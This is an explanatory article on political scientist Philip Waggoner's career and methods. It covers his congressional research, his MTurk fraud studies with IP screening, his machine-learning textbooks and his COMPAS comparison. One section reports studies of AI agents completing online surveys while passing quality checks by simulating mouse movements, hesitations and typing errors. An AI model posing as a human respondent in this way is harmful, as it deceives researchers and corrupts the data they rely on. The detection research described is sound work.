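# Philip Waggoner: political scientist, survey methodologist and co-author of a survey on AI consciousness

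## Training and career

Philip D. Waggoner is an American political scientist and data scientist. He wrote his doctorate on how members of the US Congress choose which bills to introduce, and has since worked at several universities, the polling firm YouGov and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation that studies how societies should manage artificial intelligence. Readers interested in AI consciousness will most likely encounter him as a co-author of one paper, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025). It reports a survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults on whether AI systems have subjective experience now or ever will. The paper defines subjective experience as the capacity to perceive and feel from a single point of view, and uses it as an umbrella term for consciousness and sentience. Waggoner is the seventh of nine authors,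 who also include the philosopher David Chalmers, and is credited with statistical work.

### Colorado and Columbia

Waggoner earned a BA in political science from Colorado State University in 2011 and a master's degree in public administration from the University of Colorado Denver in 2013. According to a curriculum vitae he prepared in about 2017, he worked for the town of Milliken, Colorado, through a fellowship from 2012 to 2014, as a management associate and court clerk. His first conference paper, which he presented at three meetings in 2013, was about community justice and how to reduce reoffending.

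His first listed work on public opinion was as a non-resident research assistant to the political scientist Robert Y. Shapiro on Columbia University's Public Opinion Project, from July to September 2013. Their connection lasted into his YouGov years. An undated University of Virginia profile from that time describes him as a research scholar at Columbia's Institute for Social and Economic Research and Policy, working closely with Shapiro.

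Back in Denver, he worked as a research and teaching assistant to Callie Rennison in the 2013–14 academic year, helping to teach research methods and graduate statistics. From January to July 2014 he was also a policy analyst for the minority party's office in the Colorado House of Representatives. These jobs overlapped, so at least one was presumably part-time.

### The Houston doctorate

Waggoner moved to the University of Houston in August 2014, earned an MA there in 2017 and completed his PhD in August 2018. Justin H. Kirkland supervised his dissertation, and the other committee members were Brandon Rottinghaus, Jennifer H. Clark, Boris Shor and Stanford's Justin Grimmer. Much of his teaching at Houston was quantitative, including graduate courses in measurement theory and multivariate statistics. He also taught American and Texas government at nearby Lone Star College in the summers.

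The earliest journal article on Waggoner's curriculum vitae, which he wrote with Scott Clifford and Ryan Jewell in 2015, concerns survey samples from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. Researchers widely use it to recruit survey respondents. These respondents form a convenience sample, a group chosen because they are easy to reach. Unlike with a random sample, there is no statistical reason to expect a convenience sample to resemble the wider population.

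Most of his graduate work, though, was about Congress. He wrote papers on the letters that members send to the president and on whether experience in a state legislature helps candidates in national elections. The dissertation began under the title "Sponsorship and Specialization in Congress" and ended as *Bill Sponsorship in Congress*. A member sponsors a bill by introducing it, and there are few limits on how many bills a member may introduce or on what subjects. Earlier scholars had mostly treated sponsorship as a way of taking public positions or setting the legislative agenda. Waggoner (2018), in *Bill Sponsorship in Congress*, asked whether members also use it for other purposes, and he looked in three places:

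- Representation: whether members introduce bills on the subjects that matter to the people in their districts.
- Careerism: whether members concentrate their bills on the subjects their committees handle, and so make careers as specialists.
- Issue ownership and trespassing: whether members keep to the issues that voters associate with their own party or work on issues associated with the other one.

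He explained the first of these most fully in public. Political scientists distinguish between delegates, who carry out their constituents' wishes, and trustees, who use their own judgement about what serves the district. If members of the House act as delegates, their bills should follow their constituents' priorities. Testing this requires measuring both.

Waggoner's essay *Do constituents influence the work of legislators?*, from the last months of his doctorate, compares the bills legislators sponsor with their constituents' priorities. He measured how much each member's sponsorship concentrated on a given issue, arguing that sponsorship suits the question better than floor votes because parties have less influence over it. He measured constituents' priorities in two ways. He first used employment, assuming, for example, that a district where many people work in farming cares about farm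 policy. He then used the waves of the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large recurring survey of Americans, that asked respondents to name the most important problem facing the country. He preferred this second measure because respondents choose the issue themselves. The usual alternative is to infer an ideology from a series of favour-or-oppose questions, and he doubted that answers to such questions always carry ideological information.

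Even a large national survey reaches rather few people in any one congressional district, so he used a technique called multilevel regression with poststratification. The researcher first fits a model that predicts an answer from a respondent's characteristics and location, then weights the predictions by the known make-up of each district. If the model predicts that 60% of one type of resident and 30% of another would name the economy, and a district has twice as many of the second type, the estimate is (60 + 2 × 30) / 3, or 40%. His estimates for 2008, the first year of the Great Recession, looked plausible. They were higher in Ohio than in New Mexico, and higher in each state's metropolitan areas than in the rest of the state.

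The two measures produced different results. Members from districts with more employment in agriculture, defence and transportation sponsored more bills on those subjects. But in a London School of Economics blog post that July, Waggoner (2018) reported no consistent link between the problems constituents named and the bills their representatives sponsored, on defence, the environment, health care, education or other issues. Waggoner's *Do Constituents Influence Issue-Specific Bill Sponsorship?*, the journal article that shares this material with the dissertation, draws the same conclusion against the delegate model. He wrote that "legislators seem uninterested, or at best, unaware" when it comes to what constituents express, and inferred that members guess what their districts want by looking at where people work.

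That last step goes somewhat further than the evidence. A farmer who wants a farm bill may still name the economy as the country's most important problem, so the survey question probably measures national worries better than what people want from their own representative. The statistical technique also pulls districts with few respondents towards the average for similar districts, which makes real differences harder to detect. The employment result may have other explanations, since large employers lobby and members from farming districts tend to want seats on the agriculture committee. Waggoner found that committee assignments, along with district employment, had the most influence on what members sponsored. The study gives fair grounds for doubting that members respond to opinion issue by issue, but weaker evidence about why they do not.

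In his dissertation, Waggoner reports that personality, which he treats as a heritable trait, affects how far members specialise by matching their bills to their committee work. He also found that the issues a member's party owns guide which issues the member takes up. He counts this and the employment result as indirect representation, in which members work on what they assume their constituents should favour.

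### Posts since 2018

His first post after Houston was at the College of William & Mary in Virginia. *Waggoner Asks*, a university news item, describes him as a visiting assistant professor of government for 2018–19. The author's note to his London School of Economics article lists funders that include the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. The note does not connect that money to a particular project.

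He then joined the University of Chicago to teach computational social science, the study of social and political questions with large datasets, statistical computing and machine learning. His start date is uncertain, but he was there in early 2021. His syllabus for *Perspectives on Computational Modeling*, a core course in the master's programme, runs from 12 January to 16 March 2021. Students began with regression and classification and went on to decision trees, support vector machines, clustering, neural networks and methods for interpreting models whose workings are hard to inspect. He asked them to hand in working code after every class. The required reading included two of his own forthcoming books. Cambridge University Press published another of his books, *Modern Dimension Reduction*, in July 2021 and gave Chicago as his affiliation.

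Waggoner's subject changed considerably in three years. His dissertation used statistics to answer a question about Congress, whereas the Chicago course was about the methods themselves and used social science for the exercises. Nearly all his later job titles also focus on methods.

He was Director of Data Science at YouGov America. The Virginia profile places Chicago before his move into industry, so he probably started at YouGov no earlier than the spring of 2021. While there, he was also an adjunct professor at Johns Hopkins, Northwestern and Virginia. YouGov conducts surveys through an opt-in panel, a standing pool of volunteers who answer questionnaires and are rewarded with points. Such a panel has the same basic weakness as MTurk, since its members chose to join, and a polling firm has to correct for this by selecting or weighting respondents to match the population. No project from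 his YouGov years appears under his name, so it is unclear whether he worked on that problem, though his role and background suggest he did.

On his website, Waggoner mentions a postdoctoral fellowship at Stanford University's School of Medicine, in the Division of Primary Care and Population Health, where Pascal Geldsetzer advised him. He gives no dates. *Philip Waggoner*, a staff profile from the Payne Institute, a policy institute at the Colorado School of Mines, describes his work at Stanford and YouGov as past and lists him as a senior research scientist in applied mathematics and statistics at Mines. His post at Mines therefore came after YouGov, and the fellowship came before the profile. It is unclear whether he went to Stanford before or after YouGov. The Virginia profile doesn't mention Stanford, which hints that the fellowship came later, but a short staff biography can omit posts.

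Waggoner's job at the Centre for the Governance of AI is the hardest to place in his career. He lists himself as a former data scientist at the centre "at Oxford", but the job does not appear in the other profiles. The centre began at the University of Oxford and has since become an independent non-profit, according to *Allan Dafoe*, the Oxford Martin School's profile of its founding director. Waggoner might therefore mean the earlier period, or he may have kept the familiar name. Noemi Dreksler, the lead author of the AI survey, works at the centre, though that alone does not show that he joined the survey through his job there.

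He is now a Data Architect at Yale University's Data Intensive Social Science Center, and he lists Mines among his earlier roles. The centre was new when staff presented it to data professionals in IASSIST's *Building a data-intensive social science center* (2024), and the AI survey paper lists Yale as his affiliation, so he probably arrived around then. His job appears to be mainly research support. According to MGHPCC, a computing centre in Massachusetts, the Yale centre helps social scientists find data, apply for access to restricted records and set up secure computing, and it restructures very large datasets for efficient use. His website also lists the University of Massachusetts Amherst among his past or current appointments, again without a date.

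### The methods behind his part in the AI survey

Dreksler and colleagues credit Waggoner with checking code, analysing data and co-writing the preregistration alongside Dreksler and Lucius Caviola. The team collected its public sample in May 2024.

They recruited through Prolific, an online platform that supplies paid research participants and can match a sample to population quotas, in this case for sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. They call the sample nationally representative, which is reasonable for those four characteristics. However, people who sign up to take paid studies may differ from other Americans in ways the quotas do not cover, such as familiarity with technology, which is relevant to a survey about AI.

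The questionnaire included an attention check, an item that shows whether a respondent is reading the questions. Of the 838 people who started, twelve failed it and one quit before reaching it, so the team's final sample was 825.

The team had set the rule for removing those twelve in its preregistration, a dated plan of hypotheses and analyses that researchers write before analysing their data. The plan matters because a researcher who has already seen the answers can nearly always find a defensible reason to drop some respondents or prefer one statistical test over another, and may not notice that the choice favours a particular result. Readers can compare the plan with the published analysis to see which choices came later.

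## Studies of online survey samples

Waggoner's published work on survey samples consists mainly of two papers about MTurk and a piece of software that grew out of the second. He wrote all of it with political scientists he knew from Houston. In 2015 he and his co-authors studied whether liberals and conservatives on MTurk think like those elsewhere. The 2020 work was about whether respondents who claimed to be in the United States were actually there.

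### Comparing MTurk with national samples

Some scholars had argued that MTurk was unfit for studying political disagreement. In a 2013 post for the Cultural Cognition Project, the legal scholar Dan Kahan called MTurk samples invalid for research on how people think about contested policy risks. The political science blog Duck of Minerva quoted a complaint that MTurk had far too few conservatives.

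Researchers can correct for a shortage of conservatives fairly easily by giving more weight to those who take part. A harder problem arises if the conservatives who join MTurk are psychologically unusual. If they were much more open to new experiences than other conservatives, for example, giving them extra weight would magnify the error.

In *Are samples drawn from Mechanical Turk valid for research on political ideology?*, Clifford, Jewell and Waggoner (2015) compared how personality and values relate to political ideology in a large Mechanical Turk (MTurk) sample and two national samples, one interviewed online and the other face to face. The results were substantively the same in all three, with minor variation in the size of the effects. The exception was that MTurk liberals held more characteristically liberal values and attitudes than liberals in the national samples.

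Given this evidence, researchers can probably trust MTurk to show whether a trait goes together with conservatism. They should expect it to exaggerate the distance between liberals and conservatives somewhat, because its liberals are further left. The comparison doesn't show that MTurk gives accurate national percentages, such as the share of Americans who hold a particular opinion.

### Respondents with false locations

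In the summer of 2018, several researchers began finding nonsense in their MTurk data. Many suspected bots, programs that fill in surveys automatically. Others soon traced the answers to people abroad using virtual private servers (VPSs), rented remote computers that can hide a respondent's location, to enter surveys meant for Americans. In *The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis*, Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues (2020) tried to measure how common this was and how much damage it did. Waggoner is the fourth of the paper's six authors.

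They began by auditing 37 surveys that three of them had run since 2013, with 24,610 respondents. Every survey had asked for US MTurk workers with an approval rate of at least 95%. The team looked up each respondent's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, in IP Hub, a commercial database that lists each address's country and a code for its connection type. Code 1 means the address belongs to a non-residential source, such as a hosting company, so it is very probably a VPS. Code 2 means a residential address that someone has reported as a possible VPS, which the team treated as uncertain.

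Kennedy and colleagues called respondents fraudulent if their address had code 1 or was outside the US. "Fraudulent" refers to the false location. They accepted that some Americans use a VPS for privacy and others take surveys while travelling.

By this definition, about 20% of respondents in summer and autumn 2018 were fraudulent. The problem predated the complaints, as the share was already above 15% in April 2015 and a few foreign addresses went back to 2013. The team still thought it unlikely that fraud had compromised findings from before 2018, since rates were generally much lower then and replications from 2012 to 2015 had gone well. That seems reasonable for the period as a whole, though the April 2015 figure suggests that fraud could have compromised individual studies.

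Among respondents whose foreign address was visible, the largest groups were in Venezuela (about 18%) and India (about 12%). A VPS hides a respondent's location, but an earlier test suggests that many VPS users may be from India. The research company TurkPrime had shown respondents a picture of an eggplant, and a little over half of the VPS users chose "brinjal", the Indian English word for it.

Later work supports the view that these respondents were people. According to the Association for Psychological Science's 2026 article *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Leib Litman and colleagues studied MTurk respondents with a history of bad data between 2018 and 2023. In picture tests of this kind, 96% of them gave the Indian English names. Litman's team also interviewed suspicious respondents by video and found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold MTurk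 accounts. Litman has a commercial interest in the subject because he co-founded CloudResearch, which competes with MTurk for researchers' business, but that interest doesn't easily explain the interviews.

### What the false locations did to the data

A foreign address doesn't prove that someone answers badly. To find out, Kennedy and colleagues ran two new surveys. The first, on 22 August 2018, had 576 respondents who finished. It included five checks that were harder to recognise than the usual trick questions:

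- Respondents chose their birth year early on and typed their age near the end, and the two had to match.
- They named their state and city, which had to be a real place. "Texas, Texas" failed.
- At the end they had to pick their own location from a list that also held ten of the least populated cities in the US.
- They described the main task of the survey in a few words. "Judge people's character" passed and "NICE" did not.
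- They could leave comments for the researcher, which failed if they were unintelligible, irrelevant or not in English.

The team counted a respondent's data as low-quality if they failed at least one check. It classed 96 respondents (16.7%) as fraudulent, of whom 71 used a VPS and 25 had a foreign address and no VPS. Only 2.8% of valid respondents gave low-quality data, compared with 23.9% of VPS users and 32.0% of the foreign group. The difference between the last two groups means little, because only eight people in the foreign group gave low-quality data.

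The second survey, on 12 and 13 September, had 1,440 respondents. It used the same five checks and added two ordinary attention checks, which required respondents to enter a particular answer. People who failed one received a warning, and those who failed both went straight to the end of the survey.

| Respondent's address | Study 1: number | Study 1: low-quality data | Study 2: number | Study 2: passed both attention checks | Study 2: low-quality data* |
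|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, no VPS (valid) | 471 | 2.8% | 1,053 | 58.7% | 8.6% |
| VPS | 71 | 23.9% | 278 | 31.1% | 48.2% |
| Foreign, no VPS | 25 | 32.0% | 100 | 41.0% | 31.9% |
| Uncertain | 9 | 11% | 9 | 22.2% | 25.0% |

*Excludes the 241 people who failed both attention checks and so never reached the other five.

The attention checks helped but missed many respondents with fraudulent or uncertain addresses, who made up 26.9% of the second sample and 17.3% of those who passed both checks. Someone abroad who reads carefully can pass an attention check. Requiring a pass on both checks would also have excluded about 41% of the valid respondents.

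A drawback of removing everyone with a suspicious address is that this would mostly remove people whose answers looked acceptable. In the first survey, 71 of the 96 fraudulent respondents passed all five quality checks. Other results suggest that those answers were worse than they looked. Party identification and ideology correlated at 0.86 among valid respondents, as one would expect of Americans, but at about 0.45 among VPS users and 0.44 in the foreign group. VPS users also took 135 seconds to answer four questions about US politics, compared with 30 seconds for valid respondents, and still got slightly fewer right. Kennedy and colleagues suspected that VPS users were looking up the answers.

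Bots were scarce in both surveys. Six respondents in the first survey stopped at a test designed to block automated programs, and five of them were using a virtual private server (VPS). Nobody in the second survey stopped at the test.

The first survey also contained an experiment, which shows how fraudulent respondents affect results. Respondents judged six people from short descriptions that came in ten versions, one of them a control, so there were nine treatment effects to estimate. Kennedy and colleagues compared the effects among fraudulent respondents with those among valid ones. The slope relating the two sets of effects was 0.284, where 1 would have meant that both groups responded equally to differences between the treatments. The slope was 0.871 when they compared the full sample with the valid respondents.

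The second slope follows almost directly from the first. The calculation below is not in the paper, but it needs only the share of fraudulent respondents, which was about one sixth. Five sixths of the sample respond at full strength and one sixth at 0.284 of it, so the pooled effect should be:

(5/6 × 1) + (1/6 × 0.284) ≈ 0.88

That is close to the measured 0.871, so the fraudulent respondents were mostly diluting the effects. As a rule, the sample needed grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting the weakened effect as reliably would take roughly 30% more respondents. The dilution did not change what Kennedy and colleagues would have concluded from this experiment about statistical significance, and it did not greatly change the size of the effects.

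They warned against assuming the same of other studies. In an experiment, random assignment spreads careless respondents across all the conditions. A survey that estimates a group's size lacks this protection, and estimates for rare groups are especially prone to error. Suppose 1% of valid respondents belong to a rare group and 10% of fraudulent respondents falsely claim to. If one sixth of a sample of 1,000 is fraudulent, it would include about 8 genuine members of the group and about 17 false ones.

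### Screening by address

Waggoner's clearest individual contribution to this work is probably rIP, a package for the statistical language R. He is the first author of the 2019 article that introduced it, with Kennedy and Clifford. After a survey has finished, the researcher registers with IP Hub for an access key and gives the package the respondents' IP addresses. The package checks that the addresses are valid, sends them to IP Hub and returns the country, internet provider and VPS code for each. The researcher can then remove the suspicious respondents, or run the analysis with and without them. The team also released a version for the statistics program Stata and a web application for people who use neither R nor Stata.

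Screening respondents by the location of their internet connection has a statistical advantage over attention checks, because an experimental treatment can't change that location. A dull treatment may cause more people to fail a later attention check, and removing them leaves groups that are no longer comparable.

It is better still to stop fraudulent respondents before they start. Winter, Burleigh and colleagues (2019), in *A Simplified Protocol to Screen Out VPS and International Respondents Using Qualtrics*, explained how to do so in Qualtrics, a widely used survey program. Waggoner is not an author of that guide, though he is a co-author of the 2020 paper that tested the method. The screen works as follows:

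1. An opening page asks people in the US to turn off any VPS or similar service.
2. Qualtrics sends the respondent's IP address to IP Hub and stores the code and country that come back.
3. Anyone with code 1, or with an address outside the US, sees an explanation and goes to the end of the survey.
4. If the lookup fails, the respondent may continue, and the researcher checks the address later.

Winter and colleagues also recommended an appeal process in which a blocked worker enters their MTurk identification number and contacts the researcher. They had encountered two false positives by the time they wrote the guide.

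The test took place on 11 October 2018, when 406 people tried to enter a survey on MTurk. The screen blocked 85 of them, 67 for using a virtual private server (VPS) and 18 for having a foreign address. Lookups failed for six people, all of whom turned out to have ordinary residential addresses in small Midwestern towns. Nobody appealed, although one person complained that they were a US citizen abroad.

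Kennedy and colleagues took the lack of appeals as a sign that the screen had wrongly blocked few people. This is weak evidence, because an honest worker may not bother to appeal over a small payment. The test also had no unscreened comparison group, so it shows that the screen blocks suspicious addresses but not how much it improves the answers.

Every such screen depends on its database, which needs constant updating as people find new ways to hide. Kennedy and colleagues found that IP Hub agreed with one rival service on 97.3% of respondents but with another on only 88.5%. The second rival blocked some home internet customers and missed a major VPS provider. The rIP package seems to have had little recent attention. Ecosyste.ms' *rIP*, a page in an index of open-source software, lists the package's latest release as about seven years old.

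### Answers written with AI

The bigger change since 2020 is that a respondent with a genuine American address can now have a chatbot write the answers. An address check won't detect this. Some of the quality checks from 2018, such as looking for answers like "NICE", are also less reliable now because they depended on careless respondents writing careless text. Lin (2026) argues in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* that researchers can no longer treat careful, coherent answers as a sign of good data.

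How often respondents use AI depends heavily on the platform. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on MTurk and Prolific in the summer of 2025. They recorded copying and pasting and asked respondents whether they had used AI. They suspected AI use by 83.7% of the 49 MTurk respondents and 8% of the 50 on Prolific. The samples are small, and 8% is only four people, but the gap is far too large to be chance. IP addresses were still of some use. On MTurk, 40.8% of respondents had closely related addresses, which may mean that they were working together, while nobody on Prolific had closely related addresses.

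The best evidence on AI use in Prolific studies comes from workers who donated their ChatGPT histories. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the histories of 408 weekly ChatGPT users to their Prolific records from December 2022 to February 2026. About 68% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it contributed to only 1% of their 712,930 submissions, and 21 workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. About half of these involved ratings, choices or other fixed answers, which Prolific's AI detector for open-ended text does not cover.

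This method is much better than guessing from writing style, but it probably misses some AI use. Most of the donors also used other AI services, whose histories the team did not collect, and people who cheated heavily may have been less willing to donate. On the other hand, weekly ChatGPT users are presumably more likely than other workers to use it on a survey.

Some higher figures for LLM use come from looser measures. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, a 2026 article in Nature Communications, reports that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. People copy text for many reasons, so this is closer to an upper limit than an estimate.

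An AI agent that completes a whole survey is a different problem from a person who consults a chatbot. The political scientist Sean Westwood showed in 2025 that such an agent could pass standard quality checks, and the Association for Psychological Science reports that it simulated mouse movements, hesitations and typing errors. In *Reply to Westwood* (2026), Rothschild, Barari and colleagues objected that completing a survey from a link is much easier than keeping up a believable account on a platform that checks identities and tracks behaviour over time. Their distinction is fair, although two of them have worked for or advised Prolific, which runs such a platform.

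Measurements of how common AI agents are in online surveys differ. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 respondents through ten platforms and detected agents in 11–16% of MTurk responses and at most 1% elsewhere. Even the MTurk cases looked more like conventional bots than modern AI. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded the study and built the detector, and that Westwood objected that outsiders could not test the detector.

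Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) used different tests in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. In the preprint version, the share of respondents who failed ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on another platform, compared with 2.4% of people whom the team had verified in person. If online respondents fail by mistake as often as the verified people did, roughly 4% of those on Prolific may be agents. This is still several times the estimate from Gordon and colleagues, possibly because the two studies' tests detect different things.

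Detection is likely to get harder. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found that text detectors easily catch simple AI use but do little better than chance against agents that imitate a particular person. Those agents' behavior across a survey still showed signs of AI use, so checks on the respondent as a whole are more promising than checks on the text alone. The IP lookup was a cruder check of this kind.

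In the simplest case, AI-written answers dilute an effect by the same arithmetic. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation in which AI assistance in 10% of responses shrank an effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, as expected if the assisted tenth did not respond to the treatment at all. At the 1% they observed, the loss would be negligible. The AI survey's team recruited its sample on Prolific within the period Sehgal and colleagues studied, and 1% of a sample that size is about eight people.

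AI answers can also be non-random and skew a result in one direction. In the drone survey, suspected AI users answered six of nine multiple-choice opinion questions differently from everyone else, and were more comfortable with drones recording them in private spaces such as bedrooms. Xu and Malkin could not tell whether a chatbot had chosen those answers or the respondents had clicked carelessly.

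## Machine-learning books, software and research on policy algorithms

While teaching at Chicago, Waggoner published three textbooks for social scientists who analyse data in R. He wrote *Introduction to R for Social Scientists* (2021) with Ryan Kennedy, his co-author on the Mechanical Turk research. The book introduces R in the "tidy" style, in which commands share a consistent form and run one after another, so people can read the code as a series of steps.

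The other two belong to Cambridge University Press's Elements series of short books. The 86-page *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Clustering in Political and Social Research* came out in paperback in January 2021, six weeks after the online edition, and *Modern Dimension Reduction* followed in July. Both teach unsupervised learning, which looks for structure in data without labelled answers. A supervised model learns to predict a known answer, such as how someone voted. Waggoner recommends unsupervised methods when no such answer exists or when researchers have no firm expectations about the data. In the second book, he assumes readers have some experience with R or a similar language, but not expertise, and supplies hundreds of lines of code.

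### Replacing many survey answers with a few scales

Nearly all of *Modern Dimension Reduction* uses one dataset, the 2019 pilot of the American National Election Studies, an academic survey of US voters. The 3,165 respondents rated 35 politicians, social groups, institutions and countries on "feeling thermometers" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Nobody can visualize 35 dimensions, but the ratings are correlated, since someone who feels warmly about Joe Biden probably feels warmly about Barack Obama too. Dimension reduction uses these correlations to replace the 35 ratings with a few derived scales, but discards some information.

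The oldest method in the book is principal components analysis (PCA). The researcher first puts all the ratings on a common scale, then computes a weighted sum of them, called the first component:

C₁ = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + β₃₅X₃₅

Each X is a rating and each β is its weight, or loading. PCA chooses the loadings that make C₁ vary as much as possible between respondents. The squared loadings must add up to 1, because otherwise larger loadings could increase the variance without limit. The second component has the most variance of any weighted sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. All 35 components together would reproduce the original data exactly, so PCA reduces the data only when one keeps just the first few.

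If there are only two ratings, of two politicians from the same party, and they correlate at 0.8, the first component is essentially the average of the ratings and accounts for (1 + 0.8) / 2, or 90%, of the variance. The second component is the difference between the ratings and accounts for the other 10%, so a researcher who keeps only the average loses little.

In the thermometer data, the first component accounts for 36.0% of the variance and the second for 16.6%. There is no formal rule for how many components to keep, and Waggoner chose four after looking at where the variance explained by each additional component drops off. When he plotted respondents on the first two components and coloured them by party, Democrats were clearly separate from everyone else, even though he had left party affiliation out of the analysis. He took this as a sign that partisanship underlies ratings he described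 as apolitical. That description is hard to accept, because seven of the ratings are of Donald Trump and leading Democrats, and others are of the National Rifle Association and the US immigration enforcement agency, so a party split is unsurprising.

A component can also reflect how people answer surveys. Waggoner noticed that ratings of Japan rise with ratings of almost everything except Trump, and he left the reason open. Part of the explanation may be that some respondents give high numbers to everything, a habit that PCA cannot distinguish from a real attitude.

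PCA also works only with straight lines. If the data lie on a curved surface, such as a sheet of paper bent into an S, two points on neighbouring folds are close together in a straight line but far apart along the paper. Locally linear embedding (LLE), one of the book's methods for curved data, can flatten the sheet. It has three steps:

1. For each respondent, find the k respondents with the most similar ratings.
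2. Find the weights, adding up to 1, with which those neighbours' ratings best reproduce the respondent's own. In symbols, choose the weights w to minimise Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ‖², where xᵢ is respondent i's full set of ratings.
3. Keep those weights and place everyone on a flat map, so that the same weights reproduce each person's position from the neighbours' positions as closely as possible.

Suppose each respondent gives only one rating. If a respondent at 40 has neighbours at 30 and 60, the neighbours get weights of 2/3 and 1/3, because (2/3 × 30) + (1/3 × 60) = 40. On the map, that respondent should be a third of the way from the first neighbour to the second.

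LLE therefore preserves each person's position relative to similar people, but not the distance between people who are very different. Waggoner seems to have overlooked this when he compared LLE with PCA. Because respondents looked more tightly packed under LLE, he suggested that Democrats and Republicans are closer together than they appear in the PCA plot. But standard LLE fixes the overall spread of the map in its calculation, so a compact map is not evidence that the parties are close. He also tried neighbourhoods of 1 to 20 people and found that 19 worked best, so a number above 20 might have worked better still.

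The book then covers t-SNE and UMAP, two methods that researchers use mainly to draw maps of complex data, and two kinds of neural network. It also shows how UMAP can mislead. In some of Waggoner's UMAP maps, a small cluster of respondents appeared apart from the rest, and a reader could easily have taken it for a distinct group of voters. When he ran the algorithm for longer, the cluster rejoined the rest.

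He generally advises approaching such results with "a demeanor of extreme caution". He recommends starting with PCA, comparing it with a more complex method and then checking both against the original ratings. That is sensible, but agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it may seem, because every method is applied to the same respondents and would reproduce any flaw in the sample.

### Sorting respondents into groups

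Clustering keeps the original answers and sorts the respondents. The clustering book covers six methods, of which k-means is probably the best known. The researcher chooses the number of groups, k, and the algorithm looks for the grouping that minimises

W = Σₖ Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − mₖ‖²

where mₖ is the centre (the average) of group k and the inner sum runs over the respondents in that group. In words, W is the total squared distance between respondents and the centres of their groups. The algorithm starts with k provisional centres, often chosen at random, and alternates between two steps. It assigns each respondent to the nearest centre, then moves each centre to the average of its group. Neither step can increase W, so the process eventually settles.

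Suppose seven people rate a politician 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80. A researcher asks for two groups and happens to start with centres at 20 and 30.

| Round | Centres | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 and 30 | 20 | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 |
| 2 | 20 and 55 | 20, 30 | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 |
| 3 | 25 and 60 | 20, 30, 40 | 50, 60, 70, 80 |
| 4 | 30 and 65 | 20, 30, 40 | 50, 60, 70, 80 |

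Nobody changes group in the fourth round, so the algorithm stops. W is now 700, compared with 2,800 if all seven people were in one group. A researcher could report that the two groups account for 75% of the variation and call them opponents and supporters.

But the ratings are evenly spaced, and the algorithm produced two groups because the researcher asked for two. Starting at 70 and 80 instead would have put the person at 50 in the lower group, with the same W, so whether that person is classed as an opponent or a supporter depends on the starting point. The same thing can happen in a real survey if opinion varies smoothly.

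Researchers can guard against this by running the algorithm from many starting points, trying different values of k and checking whether the groups reappear in a new sample. Some other methods in Waggoner's book also help, including fuzzy C-means, which allows a person to belong partly to several groups, and DBSCAN, which looks for dense regions and can leave people out of every group.

### Software for missing data and statistical models

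Most of these methods require complete data, which surveys rarely provide. In the thermometer data, only 50.1% of respondents rated "immigrants" and 49.8% rated "legal immigrants". Those figures add up to almost 100%, so each half of the sample probably got a different version of the question. Waggoner filled each gap with the average answer of similar respondents. The mean rating of immigrants barely changed, but the standard deviation fell from 26.7 to 23.7 because averages vary less than individual answers.

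Waggoner's package *hdImpute* fills in missing values in datasets with very many variables. It ranks the variables by how strongly they correlate, divides them into batches, fills in the missing values in each batch separately and joins the batches again. To fill in the values, it uses chained random forests. A random forest combines many decision trees, and the chained version predicts each incomplete variable in turn from the others.

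Batches help because the work grows quickly with the number of variables. With 1,000 incomplete variables, each has 999 possible predictors, making 999,000 pairings. Twenty batches of 50 have 49,000 (20 × 50 × 49). The time saved won't match that ratio exactly, because a random forest tries only some of the predictors at each split. But a variable in one batch can't help predict a variable in another, which is why the ranking matters. The package also returns a single completed dataset, so anyone who analyses the filled-in values as if respondents had given them will be somewhat overconfident in the results.

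The page *Philip D. Waggoner* on the MaRDI portal, a database of mathematical research, also lists him as a co-author of two R packages. Researchers use *performance* to check how well a statistical model fits and to compare it with alternatives, and *see* to draw the corresponding plots. It is unclear how much of either package he wrote.

### An open-source alternative to COMPAS

On his website, Waggoner says he has kept "a deep commitment to open source software development" throughout his work. He argued for it most directly in *Pursuing Open-Source Development of Predictive Algorithms* (Waggoner and Macmillen, 2020), a paper about criminal courts. Some US judges receive computer-generated estimates of how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The best-known tool, COMPAS, is a commercial program from Equivant, which treats its methods as a trade secret. Waggoner and Macmillen argued that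 tools with such serious consequences should be open source, meaning that anyone can inspect and improve the code.

They used 7,214 criminal records from Broward County, Florida, which included COMPAS's prediction for each defendant and whether the defendant reoffended within two years. They predicted reoffending from eight facts: race, sex, age, three counts of juvenile offences, the number of adult offences, and whether the current charge was a felony.

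Their three models were penalised regressions. An ordinary regression chooses the weights that best fit the data in hand, which can lead it to rely on accidental patterns. A penalised regression adds a cost for large weights:

λ × [(1 − α)/2 × Σβ² + α × Σ|β|]

Here λ sets the size of the penalty and α sets its type. Ridge regression (α = 0) shrinks the weights but keeps every variable, while the lasso (α = 1) can drop a variable by reducing its weight to zero. The elastic net mixes the two penalties, and they chose α = 0.3 for it. They set λ by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the model to part of the data and testing it on the rest. They averaged each model's accuracy over 1,000 runs.

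| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| COMPAS | 65.4% |
| Ridge | 67.1% |
| Lasso | 67.2% |
| Elastic net | 67.4% |
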